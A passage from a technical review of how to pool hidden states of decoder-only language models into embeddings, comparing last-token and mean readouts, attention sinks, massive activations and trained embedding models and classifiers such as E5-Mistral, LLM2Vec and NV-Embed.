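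The size of the state still matters for longer texts. When Badger trained a transformer and its decoder together to reconstruct the input, the decoder recovered 95.4% of the tokens in 256-token texts but only 43.3% in 512-token texts. Existing language models lose accuracy at much shorter lengths. From the last state of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the decoder recovered 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token texts, 11.2% in 64-token texts and 5.3% in 512-token texts. BERT large, which has no causal mask, had a similar recovery rate at 512 tokens (5.96%), so the mask can't be the only cause of the loss.

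Word-for-word recovery is a stricter test than most applications need. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to translate a single last-token state into inputs for a second language model, which then wrote out the text. On 16-token Wikipedia passages, the word-overlap score (ROUGE-1, from 0 to 1) was between 0.45 and 0.64, while a language model rated how well the topic was preserved at 0.86 to 0.92. In one longer example, about a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, the reconstruction changed the 37th to the 80th and the number of films from 18 to 14. With Llama-3.2-3B, the overlap score fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 256, but the topic score stayed at 0.68 or above.

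Comparing layers can also separate the two explanations, because the state has the same size in every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues recovered the most from layers 10 to 15 of 32, which fits the idea that later layers use the state mainly to predict the next token. In Gemma-7B the best layer was 26 of 28, which fits that idea less well.

Results with a different prompt suggest both causes. Ding and colleagues tested PromptEOL, which asks for the meaning of a text in one word, so that the next token becomes a kind of summary. With Gemma2-9B and texts cut to 512 tokens, the last state under this prompt beat the plain mean on two of four long-document search tasks, for example by 15.74 to 6.45 on NarrativeQA. The prompt did not enlarge the vector, so the usual last state must have been limited by what it was predicting. But when the limit rose to 8,192 tokens, PromptEOL's score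 fell and the mean's score rose on all four tasks. On Mistral-7B, the prompt did not work well on most tasks at either length.

Next-token specialisation may also explain part of the mean's advantage in search. If the state at each position points towards the token the model predicts next, the mean combines predicted words from the whole text, many of which occur in it, while the last state points only towards the word predicted to follow the text.

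## What does averaging over positions keep and lose?

Averaging cancels noise that differs from token to token, but it also weakens a signal that only a few tokens carry. A simple model shows which effect is larger.

### When averaging beats a single token

Suppose a probe scores each of the n tokens in a text, and the scores vary independently with standard deviation s. In texts with the property the probe detects, such as being a complaint, k of the n tokens score d higher on average. Real scores don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the results are only an illustration.

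One of those k tokens separates the two classes by d/s standard deviations. Averaging reduces the difference between the classes to k · d/n, but it also reduces the standard deviation, to s/√n. The separation becomes

(k · d/n) / (s/√n) = k · d / (s · √n)

This is larger than d/s when k is greater than √n. In a text of 100 tokens, the average gives the larger ratio if more than 10 tokens carry the signal. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the threshold is about 32, a much smaller share of the text.

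If the scores are normally distributed, a separation of D standard deviations gives an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When d = s, one informative token gives an AUROC of 0.76. Averaging over 100 tokens gives 0.64 if 5 of them are informative and 0.96 if 25 are.

The last token can collect evidence from the whole text, so its shift may be larger than d, the shift of the other informative tokens. If its shift is 2d, the average needs about 20 informative tokens out of 100 to match it. If the last token has no shift, its AUROC is 0.5, and the average has a higher AUROC for any k above zero.

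The causal mask also limits k, because a word can only affect its own state and later ones. If the first sign of a complaint comes at position 92 of 100, at most nine states can reflect it. In that case, an informative last token works better than the average. But a single "terrible" near the start can shift dozens of later states, so k can be much larger than the number of words that signal the complaint.

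The effect of averaging when k is small is usually called dilution. Hazenoot and colleagues describe it as the weakness of averaging, and their results are consistent with that. The last-token readout did best at detecting environmental content, and max pooling did best on social and governance content. The same problem arises in safety monitoring when only one sentence of a long conversation is harmful.

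Averaging only the k informative tokens would give a separation of √k · d/s, which is at least as good as either readout. With 5 informative tokens out of 100 and d = s, the AUROC would be 0.94. However, this requires knowing which tokens are informative. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) proves that averaging the informative vectors, with no weight on the rest, is also the best choice when the goal is to stay as close as possible to those vectors. The plain average over all vectors is equally good only if every vector is informative or if the informative and uninformative vectors have the same mean.

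For that goal, only the share of informative tokens, k/n, matters, so 10 informative tokens out of 100 are as good as 100 out of 1,000. For telling two classes apart, the longer text is better by a factor of √10, because averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise. Brothers tested pooling on games, simulated agents and images, not on language models.

### Noise that tokens share

The tokens of one text are unlikely to have independent noise. They share a topic, a language and a style, and attention copies information from earlier positions into later ones. If the scores of any two tokens have a correlation of ρ, the separation of the average becomes

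k · d / (s · √(n · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)))

For 100 tokens, even a correlation of 0.1 raises the break-even point from 10 informative tokens to 33. The table shows the AUROC of the average for d = s, at which a single informative token alone gives an AUROC of 0.76.

| Informative tokens out of 100 | Independent noise | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
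| 50 | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

Adding more text no longer solves the problem. Even if every token is informative, the separation cannot exceed d/(s · √ρ), which is about 3.2 times that of a single token for ρ = 0.1. The average also needs at least a fraction √ρ of the tokens to be informative, or about 32% for the same ρ. For example, if a complaint probe also reacts to restaurants, every token of a restaurant review may score too high, and averaging does not remove that error.

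### Texts with the same average

Averaging can hide the difference between a mixed review and a bland one. A review that praises the food and condemns the service might have four tokens that score 5, 5, −5 and −5 on a sentiment probe, while a bland review's four tokens all score 0. Both average to 0. The average also ignores the order of the states. But in a decoder-only model each state depends on the words before it, so changing the word order usually changes the average.

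Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how much real texts suffer from this. They treat the token states of a text as a cloud of points with a mean m and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the cloud spreads in each direction. They first divide all states by the length of the mean, so that m has length 1. For two texts, their measure of collapse is

collapse = (1 − d_mean) · d_spread

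d_mean = |m − m′|² / 4

d_spread = tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(Σ^(1/2) Σ′ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2)) / 4

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If both clouds spread along the same axes, d_spread is a quarter of the summed squared differences between their standard deviations. For example, suppose two means have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so d_mean is 0.1. If one cloud has standard deviations of 1 and 0 along two axes and the other has 0 and 1, then d_spread is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and the collapse is 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. A collapse of 1, the maximum, would mean identical averages and completely different spreads.

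Hara and colleagues compared all 499,500 pairs of texts from a set of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They used four base models and eight embedding models made from them by contrastive training.

| Base model | Average collapse | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
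| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

Collapse fell in seven of the eight cases, mainly because the states within each text moved closer to their mean, leaving little spread for averaging to discard. Hara and colleagues suggest that the states move closer because the contrastive training loss depends only on their average, which encourages the model to put the useful information into every state.

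Low collapse does not guarantee a good embedding. If a model gave every token of every text the same state, the spread and the collapse would both be zero, but the average would be useless. Across the 12 models, lower collapse was associated with higher scores on a benchmark of 41 embedding tasks (rank correlation −0.68). But the comparison mixes base models with models trained for embedding tasks, and that training could reduce collapse and raise scores independently.

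All 12 models are encoders with bidirectional attention and between 30 and 137 million parameters, so the results do not show how much the average loses in a decoder-only model like Llama. The measure may not work there, because it assumes that the total variance of the scaled states is at most 2, and Hara and colleagues warn that it may fail when the spread is extremely large. Many decoder-only models have one state, usually at the first position, that is so large that the others hardly matter. With 100 states, the total variance would then be about 99.

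### Very large first states

An attention sink is a position that receives much of the attention from later positions, regardless of the text's content. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a strong correlation between this attention and the norm of the first token's hidden state in early layers.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that the largest entry in the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, while the median size was 0.2. Only about four entries in a short text were unusually large, and they appeared in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

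A rough calculation shows what one such entry does to an average. A LLaMA2-7B state has 4,096 numbers, so a state whose entries all had a size of 0.2 would have a length of 12.8. Suppose the other states of each text average to a vector of that length, and that these vectors are at right angles for two unrelated texts. If both texts also have a first state with an entry of 2,622 in the same dimension, their mean-pooled vectors have these cosine similarities:

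| Tokens in each text | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |

Without the first state, all three would be 0. The problem is therefore worst for short texts such as search queries.

A large entry that never changes is less of a problem for a linear probe, because it adds the same amount to every score and leaves their order unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that the largest activation was nearly constant across 100 sequences, with a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. But averaging over positions divides this activation by the number of tokens, so it contributes about 51 in a 50-token text and 26 in a 100-token text. If complaints tend to be longer than other reviews, a difference-of-means probe can end up measuring length.

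The effect also depends on the layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the large values appear in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. Averages of middle layers, which many probes use, are therefore more susceptible to them than averages of the final layer. Scaling every state to the same length before averaging would also limit the effect, but would discard any information in the lengths.

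### Which tokens to leave out

The first token is the easiest to leave out of the average, because a shared start token has the same state in every text. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first position attend to the whole prompt in one layer. The average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on four image-question benchmarks rose from 77.26% to 78.62%. They did not test whether including the new first state improves a mean-pooled readout.

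It is better to leave the first token's state out of the average but keep the token in the input, because the model relies on the massive activations at that position. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its accuracy on a set of question-answering tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their usual values left accuracy almost unchanged, so the model needs these activations to be present but doesn't need them to vary with the input.

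Dropping position 1 may not remove every large state. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop can also have one, and in Mixtral-8x7B, words such as "and" and "of" can too. *House of Cards* (2024) found that without a start token, Mistral-7B's massive activations were at the first full stop, not at the first position. Adding a start token moved them from the full stop to that token.

Removing the start token from the input does not always solve the problem either. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that this removes the sink in models that always saw a start token in training. Models trained without one develop a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first. That token may be part of the text, so leaving it out of the average can lose content. Checking the lengths of the states at the chosen layer is safer than assuming where the large ones are.

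Template tokens and instructions are also often excluded from the mean, but the effect of excluding them depends on their position. If they come before the text, their states are the same for every text. Including them makes all texts look more similar under cosine similarity. If the texts are equally long, however, it doesn't change how well a linear probe separates the classes, because it shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. Template tokens after the text can attend to it, so their states may add noise or useful information. It is worth testing whether to exclude these, especially since a last-token readout often uses the last of them.

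### When other tokens attend to the sink

A sink can also weaken an average indirectly, by drawing attention away from the text's words. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Look Both Ways and No Sink* when they turned decoder-only models into encoders without training. They changed the mask in the upper layers and averaged the final states, excluding those of the instruction before the text.

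When only a few layers of TinyLlama-1.1B were changed, reversing the causal mask worked better than removing it. This was unexpected, because a reversed mask lets each token attend only to itself and later tokens, while removing the mask lets every token see the whole text. Attention maps suggested an explanation. Without a mask, the tokens still attended mostly to the first token, which the reversed mask made impossible.

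Lin and colleagues then removed the causal mask but stopped other tokens from attending to the first one in the converted layers. This gave higher peak scores than the earlier variants on three Llama-type models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. When they blocked the first token in every layer of the model, the second token became the sink, and the benefit largely disappeared.

The method also helped E5-mistral, a trained embedding model. Its average score on 15 embedding tasks was 68.4 without changes, 70.9 with the causal mask removed in some layers, and 72.8 with the first token blocked in the converted layers. Combining both kinds of layer raised it to 74.0. Lin and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of layers, and the best number varied between tasks.

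These gains come from changing the attention, which changes the states of the other tokens. Lin and colleagues did not compare averages with and without the first state, so their results do not show how much its size harms the average.

### Giving later tokens more weight

Another option is to keep all tokens but trust the later ones more. Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, an early method for search with decoder-only models, proposed the weights

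w_i = i / (1 + 2 + … + n)

*MEXA* later used these weights, which rise from 0.1 to 0.4 for four tokens. Muennighoff chose them because earlier states are computed from less of the text. In a text of 100 tokens, the second half gets about 75% of the weight.

Position weights can reduce separation. In the noise model with independent noise, if 10 of 100 tokens are informative, the plain average has a separation of d/s. Position weights raise this to 1.64 · d/s if the informative tokens come last, but lower it to 0.09 · d/s if they come first. If all 100 tokens are informative, the weights lower the separation from 10 · d/s to 8.7 · d/s, because uneven weights cancel less noise.

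Position weights also nearly remove a large first state's contribution to the average. In a text of 100 tokens, the first state's weight falls from 1/100 to 1/5,050, so an entry of 2,622 contributes 0.5 instead of 26. Muennighoff did not give this as a reason for using position weights, and the benefit would be smaller in the final layer, where such entries have shrunk.

Muennighoff's results are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2021. The table shows average precision on USEB, a set of tasks that includes finding duplicate questions and related scientific papers.

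| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Last token | Plain mean | Position-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 34.4 | 40.7 | 40.8 |
| After contrastive training | not reported | 53.0 | 54.2 |

In the frozen model, both averages scored well above the last token, but weighting the mean made almost no difference. It raised the score for scientific papers from 55.1 to 57.5 and lowered the score for paraphrased tweets from 51.8 to 49.9. After training, the weighted mean led by 1.2 points. In a separate test on five search datasets, a trained model with 125 million parameters scored 0.315 with the weighted mean and 0.208 with the last token (NDCG@10, on a scale from 0 to 1).

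The gap was much smaller in a later model. Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Vision-Language Model as User Intent-aware Encoder for Composed Image Retrieval*, trained Qwen-VL-Chat with each readout to find a product from a photo and a requested change, such as longer sleeves. Average recall was 65.70% with an end-of-sequence token, 65.61% with the plain mean and 66.17% with position weights.

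## Which readout do trained embedding models and classifiers use?

Most embedding models made from decoder-only models either keep the causal mask and use the last-token readout, or remove the mask and use the mean-pooled readout. Both designs can work well because training moves information to the positions that the readout uses. A trained model's readout is therefore weak evidence about which readout suits a frozen model, which has not been trained for the task.

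### How training moves information

Let z be the vector that the readout produces, and g the gradient of the training loss with respect to z. The gradient at each final-layer state is then

last-token readout: g at the last position, 0 at every other position

mean-pooled readout: g/n at each of the n positions

With a last-token readout, training on the soup sentence changes which information from "cold" reaches the full stop in earlier layers, but it doesn't act directly on the final state at "cold". Training with a mean-pooled readout pushes all five final states towards a vector that suits the whole sentence.

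Even after training, the causal mask prevents each state from using later tokens, so the state at "The" still can't reflect the complaint. In principle, training can work around this by making the early state vectors short and the last one long, so that the average points in almost the same direction as the last state. The model would have to detect the last position, for instance from an end-of-sequence token.

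The information can end up at a specific token. In *Mind Your Special Tokens!*, Musacchio, Semeraro and Glavaš (2026) trained an embedding model for images and text from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with a last-token readout and no end-of-sequence token. Most of the training inputs ended in a newline. On search tasks, the model ranked a correct result first 61.2% of the time when test inputs ended with punctuation and a newline, but only 41.1% of the time when the same content ended with neither. When they varied the endings at random during training, the two figures were 59.9% and 57.3%. Adding an end-of-sequence token to every input also removed most of the problem, so trained last-token models have good reason to use one.

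Trained embedding models usually read the final layer because training puts the information there. In a model without that training, an earlier layer can work better. Tang and Yang (2024), in *Pooling and Attention*, read the end-of-sequence state from every layer of a frozen Mistral-7B. The best layer beat the final one by 0.08 on sentence similarity and by 0.04 on search, on a scale from 0 to 1.

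### E5-Mistral: causal mask and last token

In *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made E5-Mistral from Mistral-7B and kept the causal mask. They appended an end-of-sequence token to every query and document and used that token's final-layer state as the embedding. They put a one-sentence task description before each query but not before documents, so a search engine can compute document vectors in advance and reuse them for any task.

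The training loss for one query is

loss = −log( exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / [exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) + sum of exp(cos(q, d⁻)/τ)] )

Here q is the query's vector, d⁺ is the vector of a matching document, and the sum runs over the vectors d⁻ of documents that don't match. The temperature τ is 0.02, so small differences in cosine change the loss a lot. If the matching document has a cosine of 0.8 and the only other document has 0.7, the loss is about 0.007. Swapping the two values raises it to about 5.

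Most of the non-matching documents belong to other queries in the same batch. The rest are hard negatives, which appear relevant but aren't. For a query about using Power BI for data analysis, a language model wrote a Power BI tutorial as the match and a text about Excel as the hard negative. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced 500,000 such examples in 93 languages. Adding 13 public datasets brought the total to about 1.8 million. Wang and colleagues trained on them once, in fewer than 1,000 steps, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

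E5-Mistral scored 66.6 on MTEB (the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), 2.4 points above the best earlier model. MTEB averages results on 56 datasets for tasks such as search, classification and clustering. On the 15 search datasets alone, E5-Mistral scored 56.9. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) tested a slightly different version of Mistral-7B, kept frozen, on the same 15 datasets. With the causal mask and position weights like those of *SGPT*, the frozen model scored 10.4.

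The model probably didn't learn much about language in fewer than 1,000 training steps. Most of what E5-Mistral needed was probably already in Mistral-7B, but not in a form that the cosine between simple readouts could capture. In line with this, Wang and colleagues found that training on very large sets of loosely matched text pairs, an important first step for BERT-style models, added little for Mistral-7B.

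### LLM2Vec: no mask and a mean

BehnamGhader and colleagues took the other route. Their method, LLM2Vec, has three steps and needs no labelled data:

1. They remove the causal mask.
2. They train the model to use its new access to later tokens. They replace some of the tokens with an underscore and have the model predict what was there. In "The soup was _ .", the model predicts "cold" from the state at "was", the same position that would predict it in ordinary next-token training. That state can now also attend to the full stop.
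3. They apply contrastive training. Each sentence goes through the model twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random. Training pulls the two resulting vectors together and pushes the vectors of other sentences away.

For a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the second step took 100 minutes on one GPU and the third took three hours. The table shows average scores on the full MTEB. All columns after the first use the plain mean.

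| Model | Causal, position-weighted mean | Step 1 | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 35.05 | – | 41.43 | 49.42 |
| Llama-2-7B | 44.54 | – | 45.70 | 55.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.46 | 46.86 | 49.43 | 56.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.98 | 30.56 | 48.84 | 56.23 |

Removing the mask without further training lowered Llama-3-8B's score by more than 13 points. It also lowered the scores of Sheared-LLaMA and Llama 2 on a smaller set of 15 tasks. Such drops are expected in models that have never attended to later tokens, but Mistral-7B's score rose by 4.4 points. The masked-token step then raised Llama-3-8B's score by 18.3 points, most of which made up for the earlier loss. The contrastive step added between 7 and 10 points in every model, but the last column combines it with the new mask, so the table can't show how much the mask contributed to the final scores.

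BehnamGhader and colleagues also compared the end-of-sequence token, the plain mean and the position-weighted mean as readouts on the 15 tasks. They left the task instruction's tokens out of both averages. In the causal models, before any training, averaging beat the end-of-sequence token. After all three steps, all the readouts worked, and the plain mean worked best.

Two further tests show where the information went. The first used 35 groups of sentences with the same opening and different endings, and averaged only the states of the opening. In Sheared-LLaMA, after the first two steps, these averages were clearly more similar when the endings had similar meanings. The opening's states therefore contained information about the ending, which the causal mask would have prevented.

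In the second test, a linear classifier labeled single words, for example by part of speech. The masked-token training improved the results for every model and task, but adding the contrastive training made them worse. Contrastive training adjusts the states so that their average describes the sentence, and it seems to have removed some of their information about individual words.

### Crossing the mask with the readout

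E5-Mistral and LLM2Vec differ in mask, readout and training data, so comparing their scores doesn't show which choice mattered. In *NV-Embed*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B with each combination of mask and readout. They removed the mask at the start of contrastive training and skipped the masked-token step. The first stage used search data, and the second added other tasks. NV-Embed-v2 used the same two stages with better data. The scores are MTEB averages, and "last" means the end-of-sequence token.

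| Training | Causal, last | Causal, mean | Bidirectional, last | Bidirectional, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, first stage | 60.06 | 62.32 | 62.68 | 64.00 |
| v1, both stages | 66.50 | 68.13 | 67.85 | 68.97 |
| v2, both stages | 70.85 | 71.38 | 71.63 | 71.71 |

The mean scored higher in all six comparisons, including the three with a causal mask. But its lead shrank as training improved, from 2.26 to 0.53 points with the causal mask and from 1.32 to 0.08 points without it. (The 0.53 figure uses a last-token score of 70.85 for v2, but the published category scores for that setup average 70.60, so the lead may be closer to 0.8.) The shrinking lead is consistent with training making up for much of the difference between readouts.

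The results in v2 also varied more between tasks than the small overall lead suggests. Without the mask, the last token scored higher than the mean on search (62.13 to 61.81), clustering (58.24 to 57.44) and classification (90.10 to 89.49). The mean was well ahead on sentence similarity (84.35 to 82.27).

The released NV-Embed models use a modified form of mean pooling. Each final state attends to 512 learned vectors, a small network transforms the result, and the model then averages over positions. Lee and colleagues argue that the added steps reduce dilution. With them, v2 scored 72.31, which is 0.60 points higher than with plain mean pooling.

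*Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024), which introduced the model GritLM, reports similar results. Bidirectional attention with a plain mean scored 61.8, and a causal mask with a position-weighted mean scored 60.0. With the causal mask, the position-weighted mean also beat the last token, although the paper notes that other recent work had found the opposite.

Both NV-Embed and GritLM started from Mistral-7B, the model that improved in the LLM2Vec tests as soon as its causal mask was removed. This limits how far their results apply to other models. *Causal2Vec* compared causal and bidirectional attention in several base models after contrastive training, and removing the mask lowered the average score of most of them. Mistral-7B was again the exception. The exact reason isn't publicly known, but *Causal2Vec* suggests that its pretraining was unusual.

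### The best design depends on the task

Tang and Yang trained five designs on the same 1.4 million examples, again starting from Mistral-7B, and tested whether the differences were statistically significant. Their baseline is the E5-Mistral design. The other four use learned pooling, in which a small attention network combines hidden states from either the final layer or all layers into one vector. The table gives the baseline's scores and the other designs' differences from them, in points out of 100. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

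| Design | Similarity | Classification | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, last token | 83.02 | 72.44 | 53.94 | 45.03 |
| Causal, learned, final layer | +1.29* | −0.35 | +1.02 | −0.76 |
| Causal, learned, all layers | +1.18* | −0.33 | +1.35 | −0.17 |
| Bidirectional, learned, final layer | +0.95* | −4.83 | +2.13 | −4.93* |
| Bidirectional, learned, all layers | +1.66* | −1.43* | +2.26* | −2.46* |

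The most elaborate design was the best for similarity and search but significantly worse than the simplest one for classification and clustering. When Tang and Yang repeated the experiment with the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, this design again gained 3.72 points on similarity and lost 3.93 points on classification, but it was no better than the baseline on search and clustering. A causal mask and the last token may therefore work just as well for sorting news articles by topic.

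The effect of the mask is hard to isolate by comparing those two rows because the readout also differs. With a causal mask, the all-layer design takes only the end-of-sequence states as input, whereas without the mask it takes the average over all positions.

Tang and Yang left out the plain mean, arguing that it performs poorly with a causal mask and that learned pooling beats it without one. But the mean beat the last token at every stage in *NV-Embed*'s results with a causal mask, which contradicts their first claim.

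### Newer embedding models that keep the mask

The E5-Mistral design remained in use after NV-Embed's success. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) presents three embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which keep the causal mask and use the last token's state, according to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*. In January 2026, *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* listed the 4-billion-parameter model at 69.5 on MMTEB, a multilingual successor to MTEB. OpenAI's older text-embedding-3-large scored 58.9. A model can thus produce strong embeddings without bidirectional attention, but the gap between these two scores isn't evidence for either readout, because the models differ in many other ways.

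*Causal2Vec*, published at ACL in 2026, also keeps the mask but gives every token some access to the whole text. A BERT-style encoder with 110 million parameters encodes the text and averages its states into one vector. A small network converts this vector to the size of the language model's token embeddings. The vector is then placed before the text as an extra token, so every token in the text can attend to it. The final embedding joins the states at the extra token and the end-of-sequence token, which doubles its length.

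The table shows how much each part adds, as average scores on 30 MTEB datasets.

| Design | Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only, no context token | 61.81 | 64.84 |
| Context token in the input, last token as readout | 62.19 | 65.44 |
| Context token in the input, both states joined | 62.83 | 65.85 |

Joining the small encoder's vector directly to the language model's vector gave scores of 61.92 and 65.02. Most of the gain therefore depends on passing the summary through the language model. Removing the causal mask from the finished design lowered the scores by 0.08 to 0.32 points in three base models.

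The joined readout is also less sensitive to the end of the text. Adding irrelevant text to the inputs lowered the search score of the Mistral-7B version by 3.25 points, compared with 5.42 points for a standard model with a last-token readout. Across all 30 datasets, the drops were 4.90 and 6.15 points, so the context token solves only part of the problem.

A good embedding model is not necessarily a better starting point for other tasks. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* trained classifiers from checkpoints already adapted for embedding or for ranking search results. On familiar data sources, these classifiers did no better than those trained from ordinary checkpoints, and on new sources they were up to 2.1 points worse.

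### Trained classifiers

Classifiers also need a readout, though they learn from labels instead of matching pairs. Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, trained Gemma 2 models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. With the causal mask, the last token was clearly better than mean pooling on average, but most of its lead came from two tasks.

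| Task | Training examples | 2B, mean | 2B, last | 9B, mean | 9B, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 2,490 | 61.0 | 86.6 | 73.6 | 91.7 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 3,668 | 85.4 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 91.8 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 67,349 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| MNLI, matched (similar to RTE) | 392,702 | 89.8 | 90.6 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
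| Average of all GLUE scores | | 84.5 | 88.6 | 87.5 | 90.4 |

RTE and MRPC account for about 84% of the average gap in the 2-billion-parameter model and about 97% in the larger one. Both tasks require comparing two texts, and the first text's states can't contain information about the second. MNLI has the same structure but far more training examples, and its gap nearly disappears. With enough training, the second text's states can apparently encode the answer so that it is still recoverable after averaging. Small datasets can't be the whole explanation, though, because STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, has only 5,749 training examples and its gaps were just 1.4 and 0.7 points.

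Without the mask, neither readout was consistently better. The smaller model scored 89.4 with the mean and 89.1 with the last token, while the larger one scored 89.7 with the mean and 90.9 with the last token. Removing the mask raised the two models' best scores by 0.8 and 0.5 points, respectively, even though neither model had first received masked-token training.

For single texts, the difference between the two readouts can be small even with the causal mask in place. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B to classify patents, with four random seeds for each readout. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

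| Readout | One label out of 5 | Any of 14 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.853 ± 0.011 | 0.866 ± 0.005 |
| Mean | 0.864 ± 0.006 | 0.851 ± 0.010 |
| Largest value of each entry | 0.834 ± 0.010 | 0.840 ± 0.007 |
| Learned token at the start | 0.301 ± 0.019 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

The mean scored 0.011 higher on one dataset (about 1.8 standard errors), and the last token scored 0.015 higher on the other (about 2.7 standard errors). Other differences between runs were much larger. In a separate set of runs, the same model with a last-token readout scored only 0.785 on the 14-label dataset, and three of the four seeds failed to train. These results give little reason to prefer either readout.

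BERT-style models classify from the state of a summary token at the start of the text. With a causal mask, a token in that position has the same state for every text, so no amount of training would have fixed Yousefiramandi and Cooney's learned token, although they suggest that it failed because it could not gather enough information within the training budget. The context token of *Causal2Vec* avoids the masking problem because it already contains a summary of the text when it enters the model. Suganthan and colleagues also read from the start of the input, but without the causal mask, and scored 88.7 and 90.4 on GLUE.

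In November 2026, *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* tested each readout with both kinds of attention in Qwen3-0.6B. The model reads a text followed by questions and their answer options, such as "Does the reviewer ask for a refund?" with the options true and false. It applies a learned transformation to the question and option vectors, then picks the option whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the question's. Each vector can come from the last token of its span or from the average over the span. The table shows accuracy in percent on the 15 data sources used in training and on five new ones.

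| Question / option | Causal, familiar | Bidirectional, familiar | Causal, new | Bidirectional, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last / last | 82.0 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 66.2 |
| Mean / last | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 71.3 |
| Last / mean | 81.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 64.4 |
| Mean / mean | 81.8 | 78.3 | 76.8 | 70.7 |

With the causal mask, the choice of readout made almost no difference on familiar sources, and the last token did slightly better on new ones. The average has an unusual advantage here because it covers only the question or the option. Both come after the text, so every averaged state can attend to the whole text. An average that included the text itself could do worse.

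Removing the mask lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons, by up to 11.8 points, the opposite of the result with Gemma. The study adapted the model using LoRA without a masked-token step, and it does not establish whether more training would close the gap. Without the mask, averaging over the question raised accuracy on new sources by 5 to 6 points, but averaging over the options slightly lowered it.

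### Does the usual pairing hold?

Causal models usually read the last token, and bidirectional models usually use mean pooling. This pairing describes common practice better than it predicts results, and *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* describes two released classifiers that don't follow it. Clef uses a causal mask but averages over spans, and Decision 3.0 reads the last token although most of its prompt can attend to later text in some layers.

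The case for the last token under a causal mask is strongest when the model must compare one part of the input with another. Experiments by Musacchio and colleagues are consistent with this. Their inputs put the image before the text, so under a causal mask the image states don't depend on the question. On questions about images, averaging over all states scored 45.5%, while an end-of-sequence token scored 55.5%. On image classification, where the text matters less, the gap was only 1.6 points.

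For sentence similarity, the model in *NV-Embed* encodes each sentence separately, and with a causal mask, the mean beat the last token by 2.7 points in v2. In the GLUE version of the task, the Gemma classifiers read both sentences together, and the last token did better. This difference in input may explain the opposite results, but the models and training also differ.

The pairing of attention type with readout is a better guide without the causal mask, where no position is special by design. In *NV-Embed*, the mean scored higher overall in every comparison, but by only 0.08 points in the best-trained version, and the larger Gemma model did better with the last token. Without the mask, every position can attend to the whole input, so training can turn almost any of them into a summary.

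For a frozen model with a causal mask, the rule can select the worse readout. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that averaging beat the end-of-sequence token before training, and Ding and colleagues found the same on document search. The last token works for E5-Mistral and Qwen3 Embedding because their developers trained it to represent the text, but ordinary Mistral and Qwen models have had no such training.

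## Can prompts or repeated input improve the readout without training?

Prompts and repeated input often improve the readout by a wide margin without changing the model's weights, although no single method is best for every task. A prompt can change what the last token predicts, so that its state describes the text. Other methods average over the text after giving its early words access to the later ones.

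### Asking for one word

If the last state mainly reflects the next token, one remedy is to control what the next token will be. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, put the text into this template, a method they call PromptEOL:

This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "

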